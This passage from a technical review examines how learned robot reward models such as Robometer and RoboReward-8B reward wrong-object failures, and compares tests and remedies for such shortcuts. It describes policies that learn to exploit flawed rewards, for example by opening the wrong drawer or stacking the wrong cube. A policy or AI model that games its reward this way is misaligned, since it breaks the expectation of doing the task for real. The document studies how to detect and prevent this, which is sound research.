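Asterisks mark the predictions for the two Robometer drawer studies. The experimenters made these predictions only after training, so they can't count as tests of the rule. The predictions for RoboReward-8B and the recipe came before training, but they concerned the same starting policy and drawers, where an increase was already a reasonable guess. The stacking predictions are stronger evidence because they differ between arrangements.

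They also show that the fourth step takes judgment. In the last two stacking cases, the average over all attempts was 0.34 and 0.30, so wrong-object stacks scored above average. Someone who used the drawer task's comparison would have wrongly predicted an increase both times. To choose the right comparison, the experimenters had to find out how the policy selects a cube, which may be much harder for a policy that does hundreds of tasks.

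The check predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Luo and colleagues used the formula to estimate that Robometer would increase the first starting policy's wrong-object failures by 7.2 points, and the measured increase was 10.2 over eight runs. For the control, they estimated a fall of 2.5 points but measured a rise of 1.9, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

This evidence comes from two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer task included a test on a real robot. The starting policies already made the error in 14 to 20% of attempts. The experiments show that the error can grow unnoticed, but not how often this happens in ordinary robot training. Even in the simpler set-up, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 runs across two reward models.

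### Is it a shortcut?

The best evidence about what Robometer responds to comes from changing only the instruction. Luo and colleagues scored the same frames from 3,584 recorded drawer attempts under four instructions.

| Instruction | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Attempts that opened only the upper drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
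| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Scores fall sharply with the cup instruction, so Robometer does use the instruction to identify the kind of action. But when the instruction names the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle one still score higher. RoboReward-8B makes the same error, giving average grades of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one. The small advantage of successes under the original instruction may therefore not depend on the word "middle". A success requires an opening of 54 mm, while a wrong-object failure requires only 20 mm of further movement, so the score may partly reflect how much of the drawer is visible.

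This strongly supports one of the four conditions for a shortcut, that the score follows the cue. There is also good evidence that Robometer is accurate in ordinary cases. Liang and colleagues gave it pairs of videos from new scenes, in which one robot did the instructed task and the other did something else, and it chose the right video in 97.6% of pairs. In a cluttered scene where a robot had to move a bowl, RoboReward wrongly reported success 45 times, often because the robot had handled another object. Robometer never wrongly reported success there, so it can distinguish a bowl from other things on a table. It also gave stacks of the blue cube about the same score as no stack. The error occurs when the objects look alike and the instruction distinguishes them by position or a slight difference in colour.

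A shortcut would explain this if the training data rarely required the model to tell the right object from the wrong one, but nobody has published how often it did. When Robometer's developers paired a video with another task's instruction, they took both from the same dataset half of the time, but the instruction did not have to come from the same scene or describe the same action on a neighbouring object. They added one dataset because many of its scenes contain similar objects, such as a lighter and a darker tray, but it supplies only 2,254 of about 1.06 million training videos, or 0.2%.

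RoboReward's training data has the same gap. Lee and colleagues used language models to write new instructions that the robot in a successful video doesn't carry out. For a robot that puts a pepper in a pot, their examples are to put the pepper on a shelf, which changes the destination, or to clean the pot, which changes the action. In describing the method, they don't say how many of the new instructions keep the action but name a similar object beside the original one.

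The other possibility is that the models can't connect "middle" with the correct drawer, as earlier results on vision-language models suggest. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that a general-purpose model scored some failures much lower once its prompt included a video of a similar failure. But they describe those failures, which included grabbing the wrong object, as visually obvious. Two identical drawers are a harder case, so this finding doesn't help much here.

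Luo and colleagues attribute the error to the training data and recommend adding failures in which the robot does the same action to another object in the scene. They didn't retrain either reward model on such examples, which would have tested whether the models can recognize such failures. The drawer error therefore meets two of the conditions for a shortcut, but the condition about the training data is plausible and still unconfirmed.

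## Which tests for shortcuts work on reward models

Luo and colleagues found the drawer error because they had decided beforehand to count wrong-object failures separately. A developer with a new reward model usually doesn't know which error to look for. Vision researchers have several tests for shortcuts, but some work only if the tester already suspects the right cue, and most examine only images that already exist.

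### Held-out accuracy

A shortcut also works on new data that resembles the training data, so accuracy on such data can't reveal it. Accuracy still matters, though. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on its grades. They tested the model they had started from and versions saved at different stages of its training, using each one's grades to train policies in three simulated tasks. They measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted grade and the correct one.

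On a real robot arm, the reward model with the lower benchmark error also led to better performance after training. RoboReward-8B had an error of 0.665 on the RoboReward benchmark, compared with 0.906 for Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The arm moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 50% of trials after training with RoboReward-8B's grades and in 10% after training with Gemini's.

A reward model can still have an undetected, exploitable error when the correlation is high, because the correlation describes differences between models. The versions in the simulated tasks differed mainly in how much they had learned. They had learned from the same data, so a gap in that data could affect every trained version and leave the correlation high.

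A rare error also barely changes an average. If 2% of the test videos show the robot acting on the wrong object, and a reward model grades each of them 5 instead of 1, these errors add 0.08 to the mean absolute error, a third of the gap between RoboReward and Gemini. A model with this flaw could easily rank first and produce the best policies, even if those policies learn to open the wrong drawer.

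For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that a reward model's accuracy was related to how well the trained policy did, but that policies could differ considerably when their reward models were about equally accurate. The relation was stronger for choosing the best of several answers than for training a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), also on language models, adds that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the policy's outputs differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

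### Accuracy by subgroup

The next step is to compute accuracy separately for different kinds of example. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" to mean that a labelled class contains unlabelled subgroups, and that a model may do badly on some of them. Its main example is collapsed lung, the case Zech and colleagues had worried about. A network detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with an overall AUC of 0.87, but the AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for untreated patients. The overall AUC hid this gap because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

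Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subgroups:

- Experts can list and label the subgroups in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of.
- Someone can look through the model's errors for a pattern. A radiologist found the drain problem this way, but a rare subgroup may not produce enough errors to notice.
- An algorithm can sort the images into clusters by the network's internal features. Among the collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of a cluster with many errors and 84% of a cluster with few. On a set of limb X-rays, the same method barely separated the images with metal hardware, at 29% and 26%.

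Later work on medical images identifies further limits. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures don't always match the information developers recorded. Clustering doesn't need such records, but training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation, so their features may not preserve the difference that matters, which *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) calls a paradox.

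Subgroup tests are easy to apply to reward models. One such test compares successes only with wrong-object failures, and the contrast suites of RRM-Bench-1K are also subgroup tests. Lee and colleagues also broke down their results by source dataset. GPT-5 had a mean error of 0.811 overall, but 0.283 on one dataset and 1.366 on another. RoboReward-8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot. A developer can use this breakdown to see which robots and scenes to be careful with, but it would not reveal a wrong-object error that occurs in every dataset.

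A low score on a subgroup doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut either. In another of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' examples, a network detected 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures are harder to see, which is enough to explain the gap without a misleading cue.

The most serious problem for rewards is that a policy can create subgroups the test set doesn't contain. If a kind of failure makes up one in 1,000 of the starting policy's attempts, a test set of 512 attempts has a 60% chance of containing none. Training could still make that failure common if the reward model scores it highly. The fast-spinning arm that Tien and colleagues observed was absent from the recordings, so no way of dividing them into subgroups would have revealed it. Repeating the subgroup test on attempts from a partly trained policy would catch some of these cases.

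### Edited and staged images

Two subgroups of videos can differ in many ways at once. Editing or staging a scene lets the tester change only the suspected cue. Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and the tester suspects that the reward model goes by whether the gripper is next to the shelf. The tester stages four scenes and gets these scores:

| | Gripper at the shelf | Gripper elsewhere |
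| --- | --- | --- |
| Cup on the shelf | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cup on the table | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Moving the gripper to the shelf raises the score by 0.4 when the cup is on the shelf and by 0.6 when it isn't, so the average cue effect is 0.5. Putting the cup on the shelf raises the score by 0.2 when the gripper is there and by 0.4 when it isn't, so the average task effect is 0.3. On average, the gripper's position therefore affects this reward model's score more than the cup's position does.

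Ordinary recordings would mostly contain two of the four scenes, a success with the gripper at the shelf and a failure with the gripper elsewhere. The difference between their scores is 0.8, and this difference always equals the sum of the task effect and the cue effect. A reward model that responded only to the cup, with a task effect of 0.8 and a cue effect of zero, would produce the same difference. Telling the two models apart requires the other two scenes.

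The four scores also suggest that training would still reinforce placing the cup in a robot that can already do it, because a real success scores highest. But a robot that rarely succeeds might learn just to move its empty gripper to the shelf, since that alone gains 0.6 and bringing the cup along adds only another 0.2.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on Robometer in their simulator. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, then rendered the images again and rescored them. The mean score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-object failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes. So most of the score for a wrong-object failure came from the drawer that the robot shouldn't have opened. Their test with different instructions for the same video is even easier to run, because it leaves the images unchanged.

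Edits can leave traces that affect the score, so they need a control. Xiao and colleagues, for example, pasted backgrounds from other images of the same class behind their objects. Staged scenes avoid this problem but take more work, especially if the reward model needs a whole video. An edit also tests only the cue that someone thought of, and it can't distinguish a shortcut from a missing ability.

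### Attribution maps

An attribution map is supposed to help when nobody has a particular cue in mind. It shows how strongly each part of an image influences a model's output. One kind uses the gradient,

∂R/∂xᵢ,

which is the rate at which the reward R changes when pixel i changes slightly. Another kind, an occlusion map, blurs one region at a time and records how much the reward changes.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied both to learned rewards. In one of their simple games, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square at the top left or bottom right. The reward model received two images, one from before each move and one from after. The gradient map showed that it relied mainly on the second. The agent covers the goal when it gets there, so the researchers guessed that the model gave a point whenever the goal was not visible.

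Tests with edited images confirmed the explanation that the map had only suggested. With the goal removed from the game, the model gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With a second goal added, it gave a reward close to 0 when the agent reached one of the two.

The wrong rule did little harm in a version of the game with two goals. Policies trained there on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. The learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly if the agent could reach an object that deleted the goals.

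They found a similar shortcut in the video game Seaquest, where the reward model mostly watched the score display. In Breakout, another game with a visible score, the model watched the ball. The difference is that Breakout updates its display one step after the point is earned, which is too late to help. Without the score display, the Seaquest reward became very noisy, but it could still train a policy:

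| Seaquest | Policy trained on the true reward | Policy trained on the learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score displayed | 1,746 | 712 |
| Score removed | 934 | 540 |

Although the learned reward had lost its main cue, its policy rose from 41% to 58% of the points scored by the true-reward policy. Michaud and colleagues conclude that attribution maps can predict when a reward's output will change, but not whether the change will affect the policy. For example, doubling every reward changes the outputs but not the best policy, while a small change that swaps the ranking of the top two outcomes can change the best policy completely.

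Maps based on small input changes can also understate a large problem. Tien and colleagues used gradients to explain their spinning arm, but they also had to look at how widely each input varied while the trained policy was running. The policy had already gone wrong by the time they could check this.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used image classifiers to test whether a map can reveal a cue that nobody suspects. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that the network would learn to use it. To confirm that it had, they added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted a network as relying on the cue if this switched more than 85% of the answers to the cue's class, and as normal if every cue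 switched fewer than 10%.

The maps generally highlighted the tag when it was present and the network relied on it. They were much less reliable for the blurred background. They also tended to highlight the tag in normal networks that didn't use it, which would raise a false alarm.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". The median rating for networks that relied on a planted cue was 4 when people saw only the predictions and 3 when they also saw attribution maps. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Warning participants about possible cues didn't lower the rating below 3. The median fell to 2 only with a different method, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names.

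*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) raises a more basic objection to saliency maps, which it examines for game-playing agents. The maps are made by changing pixels, but people want to know about objects, and the altered images may be unlike anything the network was built to handle.

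Two of the errors in learned rewards would be especially hard to spot on a map. A reward that follows elapsed time depends on a cue that has no location in any frame. In the drawer task, a map that highlighted the drawers would look correct, because a good reward also depends on them, but it would not show whether the model gives credit for the right drawer.

### Does shape bias predict robustness?

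Shape bias is an appealing test because it needs only a pretrained vision model and a standard set of images. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) checked whether it predicts how well robots cope with visual changes. They froze 15 pretrained models and trained policies on top of them by imitation for ten simulated tasks, then changed the lighting and textures or added distracting objects.

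Shape bias correlated with robustness in ResNets but had little relation to it in vision transformers. The comparison covered only ten models, split between the two architectures, because the others lacked the classifiers needed to measure shape bias, so the correlation for ResNets is at best promising. Performance in the original scenes did not reliably predict robustness either. The success rate of one transformer's policies fell from about 40% to 7% when the scenes changed.

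For transformers, how well the network's attention picked out objects was a better predictor. Burns and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the area shared by the attended region and the object divided by the total area they cover. They also compared two transformers on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver after changes in its position and the lighting. The model whose attention picked out objects well succeeded in four of ten attempts, while the other, which had been designed for robot control, never succeeded.

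These results are about policies, which serve a different purpose from reward models. Burns and colleagues tested VIP, the model behind Ma and colleagues' goal-image reward, but only as the visual part of a policy. It did well in the original scenes but was less robust than several standard vision models. Burns and colleagues also cite Hu and colleagues' finding that a model's accuracy on ImageNet predicted how well imitation with a visual reward worked. Even a strong relation of this kind would not address the drawer error, because a network can outline both drawers perfectly and still ignore which one the instruction names.

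### Training a policy to find the error

Training a policy against the reward can produce scenes that no tester would have thought to stage. The tester then sorts the attempts by score and watches those at the top. In Luo and colleagues' second drawer study, watching the 16 highest-scoring attempts would have been enough to show that something was wrong.

A trained policy can be bad even when the reward is good, because, as Michaud and colleagues note, the training algorithm may have failed to find a good policy. Tien and colleagues checked for this by using the learned reward to score both the bad policy and one known to be good. The bad policy scored higher, so the reward was wrong. When no good policy is available, successful attempts by a person controlling the robot could be scored instead.

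If the trained policy looks fine, the evidence is weaker, because another starting policy or a longer run might still expose an error, and different runs against the same reward can end differently. The tester needs a measure of the true outcome that doesn't come from the reward model. A full run can take thousands of attempts, which is expensive and possibly dangerous on a real arm. A simulator reduces both problems. The check before training needs only the starting policy, but it covers only errors that this policy already makes.

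Liang and colleagues suggest in their survey that optimization pressure be increased gradually. After offline tests, developers would use the reward to choose between candidate actions, then to reject behaviour known to be bad, then for small policy updates, and only at the end for full training. The table lists what each test requires and where it is weakest.

| Test | Where researchers have tried it | What the tester needs | What it misses |
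| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out accuracy | Learned rewards, routinely | Correct labels | Rare errors, and cues that agree with the task throughout the test data |
| Accuracy by subgroup | Learned rewards for real and simulated robots | Labels for the right subgroups | Behaviour that first appears during training |
| Edited or staged images | Robometer in simulation, rewards in simple games | A suspected cue | Every other cue |
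| Attribution maps | Rewards in simple games and a simulated reaching task | Access to the model, and preferably a suspected cue | Cues without a location, and the effect on the policy |
| Shape bias | Image classifiers and robot policies | The pretrained vision model | Whether the score follows the instruction |
| Training a policy | Learned rewards in simulation and on real robots | Many attempts and an independent measure of success | Errors that this policy doesn't find |

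## Which remedies for shortcuts work on reward models

Once a test has shown that a reward model favours the wrong drawer, a developer can change the training data, the training loss, or the images that the model scores. Vision researchers have developed all three kinds of remedy, mostly for classifiers. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, researchers have rarely compared these remedies, partly because each makes different assumptions about the data and the shortcut. With reward models, a remedy that works on recorded videos can also fail on the new ones a policy produces, and few researchers have tested for this by training a policy against a repaired reward.

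### Making failures out of successful videos

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation between the shortcut and the label in the training data. This worked in image recognition when Zech and colleagues balanced pneumonia rates across data from two hospitals, and when Geirhos and colleagues changed the textures of ImageNet images. Robot data are harder to balance because most recordings show successes, so for RoboReward, Lee and colleagues turned successful videos into failure examples.

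Counterfactual relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. A vision-language model describes the video, and a language model writes instructions that the same video would fulfil only partly or not at all. An automatic check then discards pairs whose grade doesn't fit a written rubric. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a 5 with its original instruction and a 1 with "clean the pot". A model that ignores the instruction has to give both the same grade. Because the correct grades are four apart, its average error on the pair is at least two grades, so training no longer favours such a model.

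Clipping keeps the instruction but ends the video before the task is finished. Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model, RoboReward-4B, with and without these additions. The table shows the mean absolute error on their benchmark. RoboArena is the part of the benchmark with natural, human-graded failures, all from one type of robot. All three training sets included RoboArena videos.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
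| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No clipped or relabelled videos | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The additions reduced the overall error by about two fifths but made no difference on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues conclude that natural failures from a single type of robot are not enough, and that the generated ones supply the missing variety. However, the model may partly have learned what generated failures look like, since the same procedure produced the failures in the rest of the benchmark, though people checked the test examples. Lee and colleagues didn't train policies on the versions with less data, which might have shown which explanation is right.

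Neither method rules out every shortcut. A clipped video ends before the hand has finished moving, so a reward based on the hand's path would still grade it correctly. Relabelling rules out a reward for opening any drawer only if the new instruction names a different drawer. RoboReward's known errors are consistent with these gaps. It misses most setbacks, which clipped videos of successful attempts rarely show. It also grades opening the middle drawer slightly higher than opening the top one, even when the instruction names the top drawer.

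A developer could fill the second gap by pairing each of these videos with "open the top drawer" and a grade of 1. But a vision-language model that can't tell the drawers apart can't reliably check such labels. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) calculates how many similar mistakes a simple classifier can tolerate. In its model, a developer edits images so that a cue no longer predicts the label, and an automatic validator is supposed to reject edits that also change the intended feature. Suppose the intended feature indicates the right label in 90% of the training images, and one shortcut that the edits don't cover does so in 80%. The classifier can then withstand any combination of misleading cues as long as fewer than 12.5% of the accepted edits are faulty. If the edits cover every shortcut, the limit is 50%.

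The tolerance for faulty edits can also be zero. If the intended feature and the remaining shortcut both predict the training labels perfectly, one faulty edit can make the classifier ignore the intended feature altogether. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, this happened after 873 training steps. A single real example in which the remaining shortcut is wrong prevents this complete failure, which is an argument for including some real failures.

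### Real failures and the policy's own attempts

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue that altered successes can't reproduce the mistakes a robot makes when it reacts to its own earlier actions. They tested a simple way of using real failures, putting them in the prompt of GPT-5, a general-purpose model. They used the GVL method to get the model's scores and measured how often those scores ranked two attempts in the same order as a person did.

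Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped. Adding a video of such a failure to the prompt raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and placing objects. Accuracy on pouring and tool use improved clearly only when the prompt also included a score for each moment of the video, which raised it by about 10%. To get these scores, the researchers sampled ten sets from the model and kept one that agreed with the human ranking.

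The example failures came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the experiment shows that a model can recognize a failure after seeing a similar one. A policy in training may produce a failure that nobody has filmed, but the experiment didn't include a policy.

A developer can update the reward model as the policy trains by adding images of the policy's behavior to the training data, labeled as failures. Fu and colleagues introduced this method for success classifiers in 2018, and Singh and colleagues also used images from the robot's practice as counterexamples. If the robot starts opening the wrong drawer, images of that open drawer become counterexamples without anyone having to predict the error.

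Labelling the robot's images as failures also mislabels its successes, but the harm is limited. With equal numbers of goal images and robot images, the best classifier gives successes a probability of about one half even when the robot always succeeds, and gives anything that appears only in the robot's images a probability near zero. The greater danger is that the classifier, like the discriminator in adversarial imitation, can separate the two sets by the lighting or the wear on the gripper. The method therefore assumes that the goal images and the robot's images differ only in success. Constraining sets address the same weakness.

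When people supply comparisons instead of labels, a developer can choose which ones to ask for. In their grid worlds with the glass of water, Chen and colleagues kept a ranked list of attempts and asked people to place in it the attempt whose rank would most reduce the model's uncertainty about its weights. An attempt that stops far from the goal is informative because a reward for calm water would rank it high and a reward for reaching the goal would rank it low. In the empty grid, the mean return rose from 12.9 to 18.1. In a task with four doors, where every method did badly, it rose only from 1.58 to 1.67. The method can select only attempts that have already been recorded.

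### Moving one object at a time

When a person corrects a robot by pulling its arm away from a laptop, the arm may also move away from a cup beside the laptop, so the correction doesn't show which object matters. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) uses the staged-scene test to produce training data. The arm's motion stays fixed, and the person moves the laptop until that motion is acceptable. The cup stays where it was, so it can't explain why the motion became acceptable.

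Ngui and colleagues tried four models on a scene with a laptop and a cup side by side. Each model learns a cost that should fall steadily with distance from the laptop. After corrections to the arm, every model assigned a high cost to the area around both objects. After edits to the scene, one model learned to avoid mainly the laptop. That model received the arm's position relative to each object, an input the researchers had chosen by hand. Two networks that computed such relations themselves made the high-cost area too wide, and an older method couldn't connect the cost with the laptop.

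The models received object positions, not images, and the researchers made all the edits. A visual reward would have to learn from edited scenes without being given object positions. The edits also help only with objects that somebody thought to move. If training leads the robot toward something else that raises the reward, such as a shadow or a second laptop, someone has to notice and make new edits.

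### Giving rare cases more weight

If the training data already contain the cases that matter, a developer can change how much they count. Group-robust training divides the examples into groups and minimizes the loss of the worst one:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ is the network's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. In the drawer example, the groups could be successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. If wrong-object failures make up 2% of the examples, their loss gets 2% of the weight in the average that ordinary training minimizes. Group-robust training concentrates on them as long as their average loss is the highest of the three groups.

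Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that this fails when applied naively to large networks. Such a network can fit every training example, leaving almost no loss in any group, so its errors appear only on new examples. Strong regularization, meaning a larger penalty on the weights or stopping training early, raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points. Average accuracy remained high on all three tasks tested, two with images and one with language.

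Last-layer retraining is a smaller change, based on the premise that ordinary training already teaches a network the intended feature well enough but the final layer gives the shortcut too much weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) therefore retrains only the final layer, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but still leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

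Koishigarina and colleagues made a similar change to CLIP, training a single matrix that let it match colours with shapes. If retraining only Robometer's last layer on wrong-drawer failures removed the error, Robometer must already represent which drawer the instruction names, and the error would be a shortcut rather than a missing ability. If the error remained, its cause would be less clear, because the information might be present in a form that one layer can't use.

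Both methods need group labels. A policy can create a group that nobody has labelled, such as attempts in which the arm spins at full speed, and neither method gives any weight to a group without examples.

### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimization doesn't require the developer to name the cue. It needs data from several environments, such as different laboratories, and looks for a rule that works equally well in each. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, give the standard form, which adds a penalty to the loss L_e of each environment e:

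L_e + λ × (dL_e/dw at w = 1)²

The number w multiplies all of the network's outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero when making the outputs slightly larger or smaller wouldn't improve the predictions in that environment.

Suppose a cue correctly indicates success 95% of the time in one laboratory and 75% in another. The best output, in log-odds, is 2.94 in the first laboratory and 1.10 in the second. A network that relies on the cue gives the same output in both, so it incurs a penalty in at least one. If the intended feature is correct 90% of the time in both laboratories, a network that relies on it can output 2.20 in both without penalty.

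*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared the method and seven other alternatives with ordinary training under the same conditions on DomainBed, a benchmark that measures accuracy in an unfamiliar environment. None of the alternatives clearly beat ordinary training. How the experimenters chose settings also affected accuracy. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% when they used held-out images from the training environments and 63.8% when they left out one environment at a time.

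*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists results from the benchmark's repository for six datasets. Ordinary training averaged 70.9%, invariant risk minimization 70.6% and group-robust training 70.1%. On the camera-trap pictures, they scored 46.1%, 47.6% and 43.2% respectively.

These results don't contradict the gains that Sagawa and colleagues measured, because they grouped examples by the misleading cue and reported accuracy on the worst group, while DomainBed groups images by attributes such as place or drawing style. Grouping robot videos by laboratory would likewise do little about the wrong-drawer error if the reward model makes it in every laboratory.

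Ovinnikov and Buhmann added the invariance penalty to the discriminator in adversarial imitation. The environments can be different experts or earlier versions of the policy. They tested the penalty on four simulated walking tasks, training the policy with two algorithms. With one of them, GAIL's return rose on all four tasks. For a four-legged robot, it rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, although the results varied a lot.

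This is weak evidence that the penalty removes shortcuts. The experimenters didn't plant a misleading cue in the walking tasks, so the penalty may have helped just by making the discriminator less confident. The discriminator also received the robot's state instead of images. On a simpler navigation task, Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit, but their figures are mixed. For example, when GAIL's discriminator made two updates per round, the version without the penalty beat all four versions with it. The idea also has a problem specific to policies, since a cue that was equally reliable for every earlier version of the policy may become unreliable for the next one.

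### Using a second model to find the shortcut

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that score written answers to questions about images. Across three datasets, models trained and tested on the same dataset without any images were on average only 1.2 percentage points less accurate than models that had them. However, the textual cues they learned from one dataset didn't generalize to the others.

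To counter this, Li and colleagues train a text-only model alongside the full one. If L is the full model's loss on an example and L_t the text-only model's, the example gets the weight

L_t / (L + L_t).

An example that is easy to judge from the text alone, with L_t = 0.05 and L = 0.30, gets a weight of 0.14. An example with misleading text, with L_t = 1.5 and L = 0.5, gets a weight of 0.75. The full model therefore learns mostly from examples that require the image. Accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the original dataset fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%.

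Li and colleagues also tested the models under some optimization pressure by having them choose the best of 64 answers. The reweighted models chose better answers than the ordinary ones in all nine combinations of training set and benchmark. In one combination, the benchmark score was 43.4 without selection, 39.9 with the ordinary reward model, and 44.5 with the reweighted model. Training a policy against the same models would apply more pressure and might expose errors that this test missed.

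Reweighting the training data for a robot reward model requires a second model that can use only the shortcut. In the drawer example, this could be a model that receives the instruction without the word "middle". It would fail on attempts on the wrong drawer, and those attempts would then get more weight. But reweighting can't help if the training data contain no such attempts.

### Asking people for their reasons

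A comparison between two videos shows which one a person prefers but not why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". They turn the video, the instruction and the reason into vectors φ, η and ψ, and the reward is the product φ·η. They split the video's vector into a part along the reason,

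φ_r = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ,

and the remainder φ_o = φ − φ_r. Training requires the first part to explain the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the remainder to give both videos the same reward, so that features unrelated to the reason can't explain the choice.

In the experiments, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the pushing task. The experimenters then swapped the colours. The table shows how often reward models that received images preferred the correct video after the swap.

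| Training | Picking, two tasks | Pushing, two tasks | Picking, four tasks | Pushing, four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons only | 16.7% | 67.3% | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| Reasons as an extra training signal | 29.0% | 81.3% | 80.7% | 96.7% |
| Reasons with the stricter split | 70.7% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the 16.7% means that the reward model mostly followed the colour. Adding two more tasks improved even the model without reasons, which suggests that part of the improvement came from varied data. Reasons also help when only some comparisons have them. In a version with states instead of images, accuracy on the swapped picking task was 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason, compared with 54.0% for a model trained on that task alone without reasons.

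Hwang and colleagues also trained policies on the learned rewards, and the policies generally succeeded more often with rewards learned using reasons. The policies trained only on recorded attempts that the reward model had scored, so they had little opportunity to find new ways of raising the reward. All the experiments were simulated, and programs generated the reasons. For the drawer, a person could write "because it opened the middle drawer", but this would help only if the language model gives "middle" and "upper" clearly different vectors and the video model can learn the difference.

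### Resetting the scene before scoring

Luo and colleagues also used the reset from their simulator test as a remedy. They returned the unnamed objects to their starting positions, rendered the frames again, and trained policies on the score that the unchanged Robometer gave the new frames.

With the reset, wrong-object failures scored 0.19 on average, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. The check before training therefore predicted that these failures would no longer become more common, and they barely did. Over three training runs, success at the drawer task rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as after training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, the policies trained with the reset never stacked the wrong cube, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

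After training, when resets were no longer needed, the experimenters also ran the drawer policies on the real arm. The robot succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened only the wrong drawer in 10.8%, compared with 17.5% and 24.2% after training on Robometer's ordinary score.

Two control experiments tested simpler explanations and simpler fixes. In the first, the experimenters rendered the frames again without resetting anything. In the second, they set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. The table gives the number of attempts, as a range where there were several runs.

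| Policy | Stacking: successes, of 128 | Stacking: wrong object | Drawer: successes, of 512 | Drawer: wrong object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 24 | 26 | 88 | 72 |
| Rendered again with reset | 102–106 | 0 | 159–162 | 72–92 |
| Rendered again without reset | 1–29 | 47–91 | 145 | 133 |
| No reward if another object moved | not tested | not tested | 25 | 29 |

The benefit comes from the reset, since rendering the frames again doesn't help by itself. The zero-reward rule fails because it took away the reward for 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, which had also moved another drawer by more than 1 mm. As a result, the robot learned to do less.

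Subtracting a video's score under the wrong instruction ("open the top drawer") from its score under the correct one ("open the middle drawer") is another simple fix that fails. On average, Robometer scores real successes higher under the wrong instruction, so their average difference is about −0.07, while wrong-object failures average +0.02, so training on the difference would favour the failures.

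Luo and colleagues also trained a separate success classifier on outcome labels from the simulator. Training their second policy further with this classifier raised success by about 16 points and lowered wrong-object failures by about one point. The reset needs no such labels, but it requires a simulator that can restore every object's position. If the simulator stores how far each drawer is open, an engineer could reward the correct opening directly. The reset is therefore most useful when there are many tasks and writing a success criterion for each would take too long.

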